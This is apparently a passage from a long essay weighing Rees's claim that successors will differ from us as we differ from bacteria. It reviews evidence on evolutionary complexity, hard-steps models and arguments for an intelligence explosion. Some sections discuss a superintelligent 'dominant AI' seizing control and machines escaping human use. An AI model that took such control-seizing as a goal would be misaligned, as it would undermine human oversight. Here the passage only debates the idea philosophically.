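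## Does complexity keep growing when there is time for it?

Rees's comparison of past and future shows at most that there is time for great changes. To expect those changes, he must also assume that living things, or whatever replaces them, will keep becoming more complex and more intelligent. The history of life seems to support this assumption, since Earth at first had only single-celled life and now has orchids, octopuses and people.

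Biologists have long assumed that complexity tends to grow over time. *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* (2025) traces the idea back to Lamarck and Darwin, and quotes the palaeontologist Daniel McShea, who called it "still the conventional wisdom". The idea is hard to test partly because complexity has several meanings. It can mean the number of different parts an organism has, such as types of cell, or the number of levels in its construction, as when cells form organs and organs form bodies. Neither is the same as intelligence, since an oak has many types of cell but does not think.

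### Gould's wall

The best-known case against a general tendency towards complexity comes from the Harvard palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *Full House* (1996), published in Britain as *Life's Grandeur*, he accepted that the most complex organisms today are more complex than any in the distant past, but he denied that anything had pushed life in that direction. Life began about as simple as a living thing can be, so lineages had plenty of room to become more complex and almost none to become simpler. Even if gains and losses were equally common, both the maximum and the average would rise. Gould compared this to a drunkard staggering along a pavement between the wall of a bar and the gutter. He always ends up in the gutter without aiming for it, because the wall blocks the other side.

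On this view, most life has stayed near the wall of minimum complexity. Bacteria have been the most common organisms since the start, and very complex species form only a thin tail of the distribution. *How bacteria grew to love baseball* (King, 1996), an interview with Gould, reports that he emphasised diversity and rejected the idea that evolution means progress.

*The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity*, a critical essay, describes Gould as holding that organisms merely "wander" into complexity and that natural selection does not produce it. His argument does not depend on so strong a claim. Selection may shape every lineage, making one larger because big animals are harder to kill and another smaller because little ones need less food. As long as the pressures differ from lineage to lineage, the group can spread out as if at random. The forum post *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* accuses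 him of deliberately misrepresenting other biologists as naive believers in progress. Even if that accusation is fair, his statistical argument could still be sound.

### What a random walk gains from more time

A simple calculation shows how slowly this kind of spreading happens. Suppose many lineages start at a complexity of zero. At each step, every lineage moves up or down by one unit with equal probability, except that a lineage at zero can only move up.

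Without the floor, the lineages would spread evenly on both sides of zero, and after *n* steps their positions would roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of √*n*. The floor has the same effect as ignoring the minus signs, so the average distance from zero is about √(2*n*/π), which is 8 after 100 steps and 11.3 after 200. Doubling the time therefore raises the average by about 41 per cent, and doubling the average takes four times as many steps. After 200 steps, more than half the lineages are still within ten units of the floor.

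If complexity had grown in this way for four billion years, one more billion years on Earth would raise the average by about 12 per cent, and another four billion by 41 per cent. The ten trillion years for which the smallest red dwarfs shine would raise it fiftyfold. Gould's argument is therefore compatible with Rees's conclusion only if the walk goes on for trillions of years and never reaches an upper limit.

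### How to tell a spread from a push

A *passive trend* is a rise in average or maximum complexity that occurs as lineages spread away from a lower limit. In a *driven trend*, most lineages move in the same direction, wherever they start. McShea drew this distinction in 1994, and palaeontologists use three main tests to apply it.

The easiest way to tell a driven trend from a passive one is to look at the minimum. If the simplest members of a group become more complex along with the rest, something is probably driving the whole group. If they stay as simple as they were, the trend is more likely to be passive. Another test uses a smaller group whose complexity is well above the lower limit. A distribution pressed against that limit has a long tail on one side. Far from the limit, a passive trend should spread the smaller group evenly in both directions, whereas a driven trend should still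 give it a long tail. The most powerful test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts how often complexity increased and how often it decreased.

Horses show why the tests are necessary. Fossils show that horses stayed between about 10 and 50 kilograms for their first 35 million years. After that, some lineages grew, some stayed the same size and others shrank. Textbooks long presented this history as a steady increase in size, because the first horses were small and modern ones are large. They would not have done so if only a dwarf lineage had survived.

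The evidence on complexity gives Rees little support. Bacteria are still abundant, so the minimum complexity of life has hardly changed, although this would also be true if a driven trend existed only among animals. In 1993, McShea compared the backbones of ancestral and descendant mammals and found no general tendency for them to become more complex. Descendant species of North American fossil mammals did, however, tend to be larger than their ancestors.

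McShea also applied the distinction to intelligence. Suppose primates have, on average, become more intelligent over time. If the trend is driven, we can reasonably expect the human lineage to become more intelligent still. If it is passive, a species as far from the lower limit as ours is just as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

### What the fossils show

Complexity is hard to measure in a fossil, so the longest records are of size. In *Two-phase increase in the maximum size of life over 3.5 billion years*, Payne, Boyer, McShea and colleagues (2009) compiled the sizes of the largest known organisms from each period. They found that maximum volume had grown by about 16 orders of magnitude, and that about three-quarters of this growth came in two jumps of roughly a millionfold each, which together took up only about a fifth of the history of life.

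The first jump in maximum size came about 1.9 billion years ago, with the first large fossils of eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Some palaeontologists think the oldest of these fossils are strands of microbes, in which case the jump came up to 300 million years later. Maximum size then hardly changed for about a billion years. The second jump, between 600 and 450 million years ago, followed the evolution of eukaryotes with many cells. Since then the maximum size of animals has increased only about thirtyfold, even counting the blue whale.

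If lineages spread passively, as in a random walk, and their number stays constant, the maximum should grow with the square root of time, rising quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Payne and colleagues concluded that no single process of this kind could explain the record. They suggested that life repeatedly reached an upper limit and stayed there until a new kind of organism could pass it. Both jumps came at about the time oxygen was rising. A new body plan was not enough by itself, since the oldest definite fossil of a multicellular eukaryote, a red alga, is some 600 million years older than the second jump.

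This counts against Gould's simplest model, but it gives little support to Rees's view, because complexity also went through long plateaus, including a billion years without any increase.

*Cope's Rule In The Evolution Of Marine Animals* (Heim, Knope and colleagues, 2015) examined the last 542 million years more closely, using the sizes of 17,208 genera of sea animals. Cope's rule is the old generalisation that animal lineages tend to grow larger. Earlier tests had given mixed results. Corals and dinosaurs seem to follow the rule, while birds and insects do not (Stanford News, 2015). Heim and colleagues found that average volume had increased 150-fold and maximum volume more than 100,000-fold, while minimum volume had fallen by less than a factor of ten.

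Heim and colleagues found that neutral drift from a small starting size could not produce the pattern, although the unchanged minimum suggests a passive trend. There was also no general pressure on animals to become larger. Most of the increase occurred because some classes produced many more genera than others, and those classes happened to contain larger animals. A mass extinction that favoured different groups could halt or reverse such a trend.

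Size is also an imperfect guide to complexity. A giant sequoia has about thirty times the volume of a blue whale, but no one thinks that makes it more complex, let alone more intelligent.

### Arguments that complexity must grow

Several scientists think the history of life has a direction that measurements of size do not capture. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight *major transitions*, changes in how living things store and pass on information. In many of them, organisms that had reproduced alone could afterwards reproduce only as parts of something larger. For example, the eukaryotic cell probably arose when a bacterium joined with an archaeon, a microbe that resembles a bacterium. If the parts seldom regain their independence, levels of organisation accumulate with successive transitions.

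The number of transitions depends heavily on how a transition is defined. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) report in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that critics faulted the original list for mixing different kinds of event. Its last entry, the origin of human societies with language, does not turn free-living individuals into parts of a larger individual. Stricter lists leave it out, but they include colonial animals such as the Portuguese man o' war, which have nothing to do with the origin of intelligence.

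It is also unclear whether complexity keeps growing wherever there is time. Quanta Magazine (2024) described a possible route to the complexity of animals and plants. In small populations, selection is too weak to remove duplicated genes and spare DNA, so genomes grow, and some of the extra DNA later makes complex bodies possible. Bacteria formed large layered structures called stromatolites at least 1.25 billion years ago, but they have not evolved into anything like an animal.

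The Cambridge palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris based his argument in *Life's Solution* (2003) on convergence, the independent evolution of similar features in separate lineages. Image-forming eyes, for example, may have evolved about forty times. He argued that the problems organisms face have a limited number of good solutions, so evolution finds them repeatedly, and something like human intelligence was always likely. *Mapping life’s disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (2026) reached a related conclusion from the shapes of organisms, that over geological time life has followed the statistically most probable path, towards more varied sizes and more levels of organisation.

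Opponents of Conway Morris accept that convergence happens but dispute how much of evolution it explains. There is no agreed rule for how alike two features must be to count as the same solution, so a list of convergences can be made longer or shorter at will. Convergence can also lead towards simplicity, as when unrelated cave animals lose their eyes. And it supports Rees only in part. If good designs are few and evolution keeps returning to them, intelligence may be common, but advanced beings should also have much in common with each other and with us.

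The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposed measuring the complexity of stars as well as animals by the energy that flows through a system each second, divided by its mass. Because the Sun is so heavy, it releases only about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A resting human body releases more than one watt per kilogram, several thousand times as much. Chaisson ranks galaxies and stars below plants, and plants below animals, brains and industrial societies. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014), he also argued that animals generally became more complex over time, in their bodies and in their ecological communities.

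The ranking works less well within each category. An elephant uses more energy than a shrew in total but far less per kilogram, so by Chaisson's measure the shrew is more complex. A computer chip uses thousands of times more energy per kilogram than a human brain. Energy flow may be necessary for complexity without being a good measure of it.

Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues made a more exact proposal in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023). Their proposed law is that a system's *functional information* will increase if many configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. Functional information measures how rare it is for an arrangement of parts to do a given job. If one RNA strand in 1,024 can grip a certain molecule firmly enough, the functional information is the base-2 logarithm of 1,024, or 10 bits. If a stronger grip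 is required and only about one strand in a million has it, the functional information is about 20 bits. They intend the law to cover minerals and human symbols as well as life.

Under the law, functional information rises if the range of possible arrangements widens or the standard becomes more demanding, but the law doesn't guarantee that either will continue for billions of years. Functional information is also relative to a chosen function. A tapeworm, which has no gut, may have gained functional information for living inside a host while losing organs that its ancestors had. For a whole animal, nobody can list all the possible arrangements or count how many would work, so functional information is hard to calculate in the cases that matter to Rees.

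Attempts to find a steady rate of growth in biological complexity have had similar problems. *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* (2006) claimed that genome complexity had grown at a roughly steady rate, and extended the trend backwards to estimate when life began. A reviewer called the method "ultra-uniformitarianism", meaning that it assumes the same process ran at the same rate throughout.

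### How improbable was intelligence?

Even if complexity tends to grow, intelligence might depend on a few strokes of luck, as the physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years into the Sun's 10-billion-year lifetime, and Carter saw no reason why the time evolution needs should be so close to a star's lifetime. If evolution usually produced observers much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star's lifetime, so most planets run out of time. On the few where observers do appear, they tend to appear late.

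He attributed the delay to *hard steps*, essential events so improbable that the average wait for each is longer than a planet stays habitable. As long as the chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *t* is small, it grows roughly as *t* to the power *n*. On planets where all the steps happen, they are spread fairly evenly, and the last comes on average after *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period. If Earth's habitable period lasts about 5.7 billion years, humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through it, which suggests four hard steps.

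Extra time has a very different effect in this model than in the random walk. If three hard steps still separated humans from some greater form of intelligence, doubling the time available would multiply the chance of completing them by eight, though the chance might still be tiny. Trillions of years could make a real difference. But the model also weakens the evidence from our own past. Observers arise only on the lucky planets where intelligence evolved, so they would look back on a history of growing intelligence even if life on almost every other inhabited planet had never got beyond microbes.

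The most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the eukaryotic cell, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues argued that there may be no hard steps at all, and offered other explanations for why these events look unique. Earlier cases may have died out without leaving a trace. The first organisms to succeed may also have filled the available niche or changed the environment so that nothing similar could evolve again. For example, photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which would now prevent life from starting again.

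They gave a good example of how the fossil record can mislead. The ancestors of plants acquired their chloroplasts by taking in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and this was long thought to be a unique event. Then biologists found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known. If they had died out in the distant past, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have recognised them as a second case.

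Mills and colleagues attributed the late arrival of humans to the slow change of the planet. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level of oxygen to live anywhere permanently, and the air has reliably held that much for only the last 9 per cent or so of Earth's history. On this account, each new form of life appeared once its environment allowed it. Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016) also concluded in *The Cosmic Zoo* that most key innovations can occur readily once life has begun, given enough time and a suitable habitat.

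Other biologists disagree about the role of the environment. *Origin of the cell nucleus, mitosis and sex* (2010) denies that physical changes prompted any of the most important innovations, and attributes their timing to the difficulty of the transitions. A recent review, *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth’s atmosphere and oceans* (2026), describes oxygen as permitting new forms of life, which often appeared long after oxygen levels had risen.

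In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) defended Carter's model but accepted that some steps had slow consequences. For example, photosynthesis took about half a billion years to transform the air. When he added 1.5 billion years of such delays to the model, the best estimate fell from four hard steps to between two and three. He thought the most likely hard steps were photosynthesis, the eukaryotic cell and the combination of traits that sets humans apart from other animals.

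Watson's strongest point is about the human step, where he saw no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Oxygen cannot explain most of that delay. Mills and colleagues had already argued that human intelligence may not be so unique, because crows use tools, wolves follow another animal's gaze, and octopuses solve problems although their last common ancestor with us was probably a tiny worm. They suggested that several human-like species may have evolved and that ours drove the others out. The animal examples suggest that some of the abilities involved in human intelligence are common, but they do not show that the full combination is common.

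Neither side claims to have refuted the other. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old, Earth-like planets around other stars, but Watson expects astronomers to find almost none. Some reactions produce oxygen without life, so astronomers would also look for gases such as methane that should not last long alongside it.

Rees could welcome the view of Mills and colleagues, since it makes intelligence a likely result of a planet's development. But they attribute that result to a changing environment, and the most important change on Earth, the rise in oxygen, will eventually reverse. As oxygen falls, they expect humans, animals and other eukaryotes to die out in roughly the opposite order to their appearance.

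### A curve that flattens

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argued that complexity would grow more slowly after 2002. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he combined thirteen lists of milestones from the Big Bang to the present. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important and that a shorter gap between two of them meant a larger rise in complexity. He then fitted an exponential curve, which rises ever faster, and an S-shaped curve, which levels off. He preferred the S-shaped curve, which implied that complexity was already growing at about its maximum rate.

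Critics object mainly to the milestones. People remember recent events in more detail, so a list compiled at almost any date, even by a medieval chronicler, will be crowded near its end and make history seem to speed up. The size of each rise in complexity also depends on the assumption that the milestones are equally important, but there is no common scale for comparing the first eukaryotic cell with the invention of printing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used Modis's milestones to support the opposite conclusion, that growth will keep accelerating. The biologist P. Z. Myers criticised Kurzweil's charts for their arbitrary choice of events.

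An S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential up to its midpoint, and small errors in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Modis may be right that growth will slow, but his lists cannot establish it.

### Evolution by design

Rees has a good reply to most of these doubts, because he expects genetic modification and machine intelligence, not Darwinian evolution, to produce the successors. An engineer who wants a more capable machine keeps only the changes that improve it, so the trend is driven. Engineers can also reach designs that natural selection can't, because every intermediate form in evolution has to survive and reproduce. An engineer can leave a half-finished machine on the bench for a year, or copy a part from a quite different machine.

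This reply changes the argument. We can no longer infer much about what comes next from the path from single cells to humans, because a different process will be at work. Billions of years also wouldn't help designers who had reached a limit. The case for successors as far beyond us as we are beyond bacteria depends on what technology can do and on what people want from it. Engineers often remove parts to make a machine cheaper or more reliable, and a society that feared greater minds might choose not to build them.

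## What does the comparison between humans and bacteria show?

Evolution has already produced a change as large as the one Rees expects, from single-celled organisms to humans, though evolution may be a poor guide to what engineers will do. Writers therefore often compare humans with a simpler organism to convey how far a successor might differ from us. They choose very different organisms, and they do not all make the same point.

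### Bacteria, goldfish and beetles

Rees made the comparison in a lecture in memory of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the atomic bomb project and campaigned against nuclear weapons. He said that creatures that witness the Sun's death 6 billion years from now will be "as different from us as we are from bacteria" (Rees, 2006, *Dark Material*). He was correcting the common belief that humans are the culmination of evolution, and he warned that people could jeopardise life's long future this century. His comparison was about time and form, and he made no claim about whether we could understand such creatures.

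Rees's wording has varied. Centauri Dreams' *Thoughts on Extraterrestrial Intelligence* quotes the version that also mentions amoebae. Wood's *What will happen to us?* reports that Rees said "a bug" instead when he accepted the Templeton Prize in 2011. In British English a bug can be a germ or an insect, and the difference matters because an insect has muscles, eyes and a brain. Rees also used the bug in his BBVA OpenMind essay, where he added that posthuman minds will have insights as far beyond us as string theory is beyond a mouse. He chose an animal much closer to us for that comparison, which was about powers of understanding.

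In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that the new era would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from "the lower animals". His reason was speed. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads, and machines would run such trials faster still. Vinge also compared humans with animals when discussing control, writing that a superhuman machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

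The goldfish comparison concerns understanding. It had already featured in the 1998 debate, and Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* records Vinge telling an interviewer ten years later that a goldfish could not understand their conversation. In another interview he contrasted the goldfish with Mark Twain. If a time machine brought Twain to the present, he would catch up in a day or two because he would lack only information, whereas nobody could explain the modern world to a goldfish.

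Vinge was less sure which comparison fitted best. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, included in Elon University's collection of predictions, he called the rise of humans within the animal kingdom the closest analogy. In his 2005 talk, he also listed fire, agriculture, the printing press and the beginnings of life, and said the rise of humans was only "perhaps" the closest.

Bostrom was concerned with problem-solving power. In his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, he suggested that the gap between a superintelligent AI and people might be more like the one between an average person and a beetle or a worm than the one between a scientific genius and an average person. This still leaves the size of the gap open, since the best-studied worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has 302 neurons and a honeybee has about a million, while a person has about 86 billion.

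The table gives a rough date for the last ancestor that humans shared with each organism.

| Organism | Source of the comparison | Point of the comparison | Last shared ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | Rees, 2006 | Time and form | About 4 billion years ago |
| Amoebae | Rees, in Centauri Dreams | Time and form | Well over 1 billion |
| "Bug", if an insect | Rees in 2011, in Wood | Time and form | About 600 million |
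| Beetle or worm | Bostrom, 2014 | Problem-solving power | About 600 million |
| Goldfish | Vinge in 2008, in Orban | Understanding | About 430 million |
| Mouse | Rees, in BBVA OpenMind | Understanding | 80–90 million |
| Chimpanzee | Vinge, 1993 | Control | 6–7 million |

The difference in ability between two lineages does not grow in step with the time since they split. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet humans are capable enough to decide where chimpanzees live. Some bacterial lineages split more than two billion years ago, and their descendants are still bacteria. A successor could therefore be far more capable than us and still be a close relative, or it could be a very distant relative without being any more intelligent.

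### What four billion years changed and what they left alone

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, is a single cell about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It has no nucleus, and its DNA, a loop of some 4.6 million chemical letters, lies loose in the cell. A human cell typically has at least a thousand times the volume and keeps its DNA in a nucleus. It also has separate compartments for jobs such as releasing energy and breaking down waste.

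The human body contains about 30 trillion such cells, of several hundred types. Almost all of them die with the body and leave no descendants, whereas any healthy *E. coli* cell can found a new population. Some of our cells are neurons, which carry signals quickly over long distances and change their connections as a person learns. Language lets people pass on what they have learned to strangers and later generations, while bacteria can pass on genes but cannot tell each other about past events.

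The difference in the number of genes is much smaller. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, less than five times as many as *E. coli*. Much of what makes a human body so different lies in when and where its cells use their genes.

The basic machinery of the cell has also changed little. Bacteria and humans use almost exactly the same genetic code, the set of rules by which three letters of DNA or RNA specify one building block of a protein. That is why, in 1978, researchers could put human insulin genes into *E. coli* and get the bacteria to make the hormone. The code differs in a few places, including our own mitochondria, the compartments that release energy from food.

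The ribosome, the molecular machine that reads the code and assembles proteins, has kept the same core in all known cells. In the 1970s the microbiologist Carl Woese used this to work out how distant forms of life are related. He compared the RNA in their ribosomes and found that archaea are a branch of life separate from bacteria.

ATP synthase is another machine that humans and bacteria share. It sits in a membrane, where a flow of hydrogen ions turns a rotor that drives the production of ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. *E. coli* has these rotors in its inner membrane and we have them in our mitochondria, but they work in much the same way.

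Such machinery lasts because so much else depends on it. A cell that began to read one three-letter word differently would alter thousands of proteins at once and would almost certainly die. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, suggested in 1968 that the code might be a "frozen accident", meaning that it could have been different at first but soon became too harmful to change.

Margaret McFall-Ngai and colleagues estimated in *Animals in a Bacterial World* (2013) that about 37 per cent of human genes have relatives in bacteria and archaea, and that another 28 per cent first appeared in single-celled eukaryotes. Nearly two-thirds of our genes therefore belong to families older than the first animals. Only about 6 per cent arose among primates.

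Biologists make these estimates by searching databases for genes in other species that resemble each human gene more closely than chance is likely to explain. They then assign the human gene to the oldest group in which they find a match. The method has known errors. Short genes and genes that change quickly can lose all visible likeness to their relatives, so they appear younger than they are. A match may also cover only part of a gene. Some human genes came from the bacterium that became the mitochondrion and were not in the cell it joined. A shared gene need not do the same job in both species, so 37 per cent does not measure how alike humans and bacteria are.

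Even with these errors, the comparison shows inheritance as much as change. A person and a bacterium have nothing visible in common, but a biochemist who knew nothing of evolution could still find their kinship by looking in the right place.

Successors might not keep so much. A genetically modified human would still have ribosomes, but a machine would have none, and its chemistry would differ from ours more than ours differs from that of bacteria. It might still share our languages and mathematics, which no bacterium does. Technology, like biology, has parts that are hard to replace once other parts depend on them. Vinge imagined a future without the Singularity in which people depend on layers of software accumulated over thousands of years. Engineers can replace such parts more easily than evolution can, because they can build the replacement separately and switch to it once it works.

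### What insects get right about people

In a message of 7 September, during the debate that Hanson organised, the programmer Hal Finney questioned the comparison with insects (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). People often reasoned that if posthumans are to humans as humans are to insects, we have no more hope of understanding posthumans than an insect has of understanding human society. Finney objected that insects probably understand nothing at all, and may be closer to industrial robots than to conscious creatures. Their failure to understand humans is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a creature that does understand things meets a greater mind.

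He repaired the comparison by considering insects instead. An insect's instincts contain a model of the world, in the sense that they connect what it detects with what it should do. A butterfly, for example, finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. The fair test is whether this model also works for humans, in the terms the model uses.

Insects do reasonably well by that test. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people, some of whom do want to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans for a very long time without needing to predict elections or fashions. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some aspects of posthuman behaviour at a level we can grasp, even if posthumans' mental life were far beyond what we can imagine.

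The argument extends even to bacteria. When *E. coli* enters a mammal's mouth, it meets warmth first and a lack of oxygen later, in the gut. Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie reported in 2008 that warmth alone makes the bacterium start to switch its genes to the pattern suited to low oxygen, so it prepares for the gut without any knowledge of animals.

Finney's examples somewhat favour his case, because he chose insects that have done well. A creature's model can be right about everything it covers and still leave out what determines whether the creature survives. The large blue butterfly, for example, died out in Britain in 1979. Farmers grazed fewer animals on its meadows and disease killed the rabbits, so the grass grew too long for the ants its caterpillars depend on. Fleeing from people did not protect the butterflies from these changes to the meadows.

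Insects also acquired their models through many deaths. Pest controllers used to mix poison with glucose, and most cockroaches ate it. By the early 1990s the entomologist Jules Silverman had found cockroaches that avoided glucose, descended from the few that had disliked it. Their instincts could be corrected over generations because cockroaches breed quickly and in huge numbers. Humans breed slowly, so they would have to predict posthumans by thinking, which Finney's insects cannot do.

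Finney's modest conclusion therefore still stands. Whether we could also predict the part of posthuman behaviour that mattered most to us depends on what the posthumans were doing, and we can't determine that from facts about insects.

### Can both sides be dominant?

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another contributor in 1998, used bacteria to question the common assumption that a superintelligence would become what he called a *dominant AI*, one that seizes control of every area in which humans care about being in charge. He thought this outcome far from certain because very intelligent beings may lack the inclination or the capacity to run everything, and he gave the example of Richard Feynman, who never ran for President.

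Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant form of life on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means. Both can be dominant because they mostly do not compete for the same things. Nielsen suggested that machines might likewise want to dominate some *niche*, a way of living and the resources it needs, that humans hardly use. Much of human life would then continue as before. We might even use such machines, as we use the *Penicillium* fungus, though he allowed that the fungus could also be said to have used us.

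In his reply, Vinge largely agreed. He called bacteria "undominated" and said one could certainly argue that they rule. He thought humans and superhumans could plausibly live in the same area, and that humans might even mistake a superhuman mind for a force of nature. Superintelligences might also prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. His one reservation was that second-rate and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck here with us.

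The figures support Nielsen's view of bacteria. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon and humans about 0.06 billion, a ratio of more than a thousand to one. Humans also could not survive without bacteria, which would survive our extinction.

But bacteria owe this security to qualities that humans lack. They are tiny, multiply quickly, and live almost everywhere, from hot springs to deep rock. Humans are large animals that need farmland, fresh water and a mild climate. The animals most like us in these ways, such as gorillas and elephants, have lost most of their land to humans, a more capable species. A machine that needed electricity and land on Earth would compete with us, unlike one on a neutron star. Nielsen's example shows that a difference in intelligence does not by itself create a conflict, but it does not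 show how much the niches of humans and machines would overlap.

### Bacteria as a model for the successors

People who liken the gap between posthumans and humans to the gap between humans and animals often worry about how posthumans would treat us. I. J. Good proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge called the idea wonderful but admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what the superior party would gain from following it.

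Vinge reversed the usual comparison by using bacteria as a model for posthumans in an essay for a 1996 science-fiction convention, which he attached to his reply in the debate. Bacteria can pass genes to one another, even across very different types. He described them as a four-billion-year-old library of solutions, in which losers as well as winners contribute to what comes later. Posthuman minds with weak boundaries between them might compete in the same way. A loser would not have to die, because its knowledge could become part of other minds. He added business corporations as a second model, since they can merge, split and vary enormously in size, whereas bacteria stay small.

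The comparison gives a definite idea of a very strange kind of mind, though Vinge makes bacteria sound gentler than they are. Many kill their rivals with toxins. They also readily lose genes they do not need, so the library of genes does not keep everything. Vinge was describing one possible future, not offering evidence that it would happen.

Mitochondria also offer a less comfortable model of how humans might survive. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria with perhaps a thousand genes or more, but a human mitochondrion keeps only 37. Mitochondria have lasted for well over a billion years by becoming part of other cells. In his 1993 paper, Vinge imagined something similar for minds of roughly human ability, which larger minds might use as components, some of them only to process signals. If humans lasted in that way, traces of us might be everywhere in the far future, but there might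 be nobody we would recognise as a person.

### How much the comparison can support

How large a difference the phrase "as different from us as we are from bacteria" describes depends on what is measured. If a successor exceeded us in number of genes by the same factor as we exceed *E. coli*, it would have fewer than 100,000. But a person weighs about 70 million billion times as much as one of these bacteria, and a successor heavier than us by the same factor would weigh as much as a rocky asteroid some 150 kilometres across. Most of these writers care about minds, but nobody has a scale on which to make the same calculation for them.

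The comparison shows that ordinary physical processes can turn one kind of thing into another that seems to have almost nothing in common with it. The change from single cells to humans involved no jump that an onlooker would have noticed, because every creature along the way closely resembled its parents. Anyone who thinks human nature must permanently limit our descendants has to explain why the nature of single cells did not limit theirs.

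The comparison does not prove that successors could surpass us by as much as we surpass bacteria. We differ so greatly from bacteria partly because we have a nervous system and they do not, and a successor could not gain that advantage over us. The claim that successors could far surpass us needs other support, such as the limits that Rees sees in the size and metabolism of the brain.

One example also cannot show that such a change is likely. Most microbial lineages have remained microbes, as one would expect if complexity mainly spreads away from a lower limit, and bacteria still live around and inside us in enormous numbers. This history is therefore consistent with a future in which one branch of our descendants becomes very strange and takes the lead while others survive much as we are.

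The change from single cells to humans took about four billion years, so the comparison also gives no reason to expect a change of that size within a lifetime.

Another difference is that people can design their successors, whereas bacteria did not design us. People can plan a machine, test early versions and decide against building the next one, so they may have some influence, for good or ill, over what it inherits.

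The comparison is weakest as evidence about understanding. A bacterium has no concepts and never tries to understand anything, so it cannot fail to understand, a point Finney made about insects. The goldfish is a better example because it learns and remembers, but Hanson objected that it too seems to lack abstract thought. Evidence from nature for the incomprehensibility claim would require a creature with language and general concepts that could never grasp how a greater mind worked, however patiently others explained it. Humans are the only creatures known to have both language and general concepts, and they have not yet encountered such a mind.

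## Could so great a change come within years instead of billions of years?

Vinge expected superhuman machines to transform themselves and their world within a few years of their arrival. Hanson thought Vinge had not given enough reason to expect this. In *Singularity*, his message of 7 September 1998, Hanson conceded that it is hard to set limits on what our descendants might do in another billion years, but he called Vinge's timing a radical claim that few people endorse. Vinge had admitted that the transition might be slower. Hanson wrote that this showed that Vinge was reasonable, but that Vinge still needed an argument that the change would be fast.

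Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, tried to use Hanson's concession against him. In the email exchange with Finney and colleagues, he argued that people who expect an unrecognisable world in a billion years already accept that such a change is possible, and only insist that it happen at a comfortable speed that fits their picture of human progress. He wrote that once machines do the research, human progress is no longer the right guide to how fast change will come.

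Yudkowsky was right about the guide, but he made too much of Hanson's concession. Hanson had said that we cannot easily rule things out over a billion years, which is an admission of ignorance. A billion years would also contain much more than research, since descendants could spread into many environments and live through millions of generations. Faster thinking would not obviously fit all of that into a few years.

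### How one machine leads to the next

Good argued that there would be an intelligence explosion because a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. He did not say how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to build. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers divided the argument into steps so that critics would have to say which one they rejected.

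1. There will be AI, meaning a machine with human-level intelligence.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than humans.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which exceeds the most intelligent humans by as much as humans exceed a mouse.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. He also made every step conditional on nothing stopping intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build successors could each stop them.

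He supported the first step mainly by arguing that engineers could eventually copy the workings of a brain in a computer. He supported the second by arguing that people can usually extend a technology once they have it. The third depends on what he called the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the gains compound, and about 73 generations would multiply intelligence a thousandfold.

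The thesis does not specify how long a generation lasts. If each took a year, the thousandfold gain would take 73 years, and if each took a week, it would take less than a year and a half. Someone could therefore accept all of Chalmers's argument and still think Vinge is wrong about the timing.

The thesis itself is also doubtful. Chalmers's main evidence was that Alan Turing helped to create the computer while the average person created nothing comparable, even though Chalmers thought Turing's design abilities were not very far above average. Thorstad (2024) replied in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries had yet to be made. The example also concerns skill at design, which is not the same as intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did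 not design computers.

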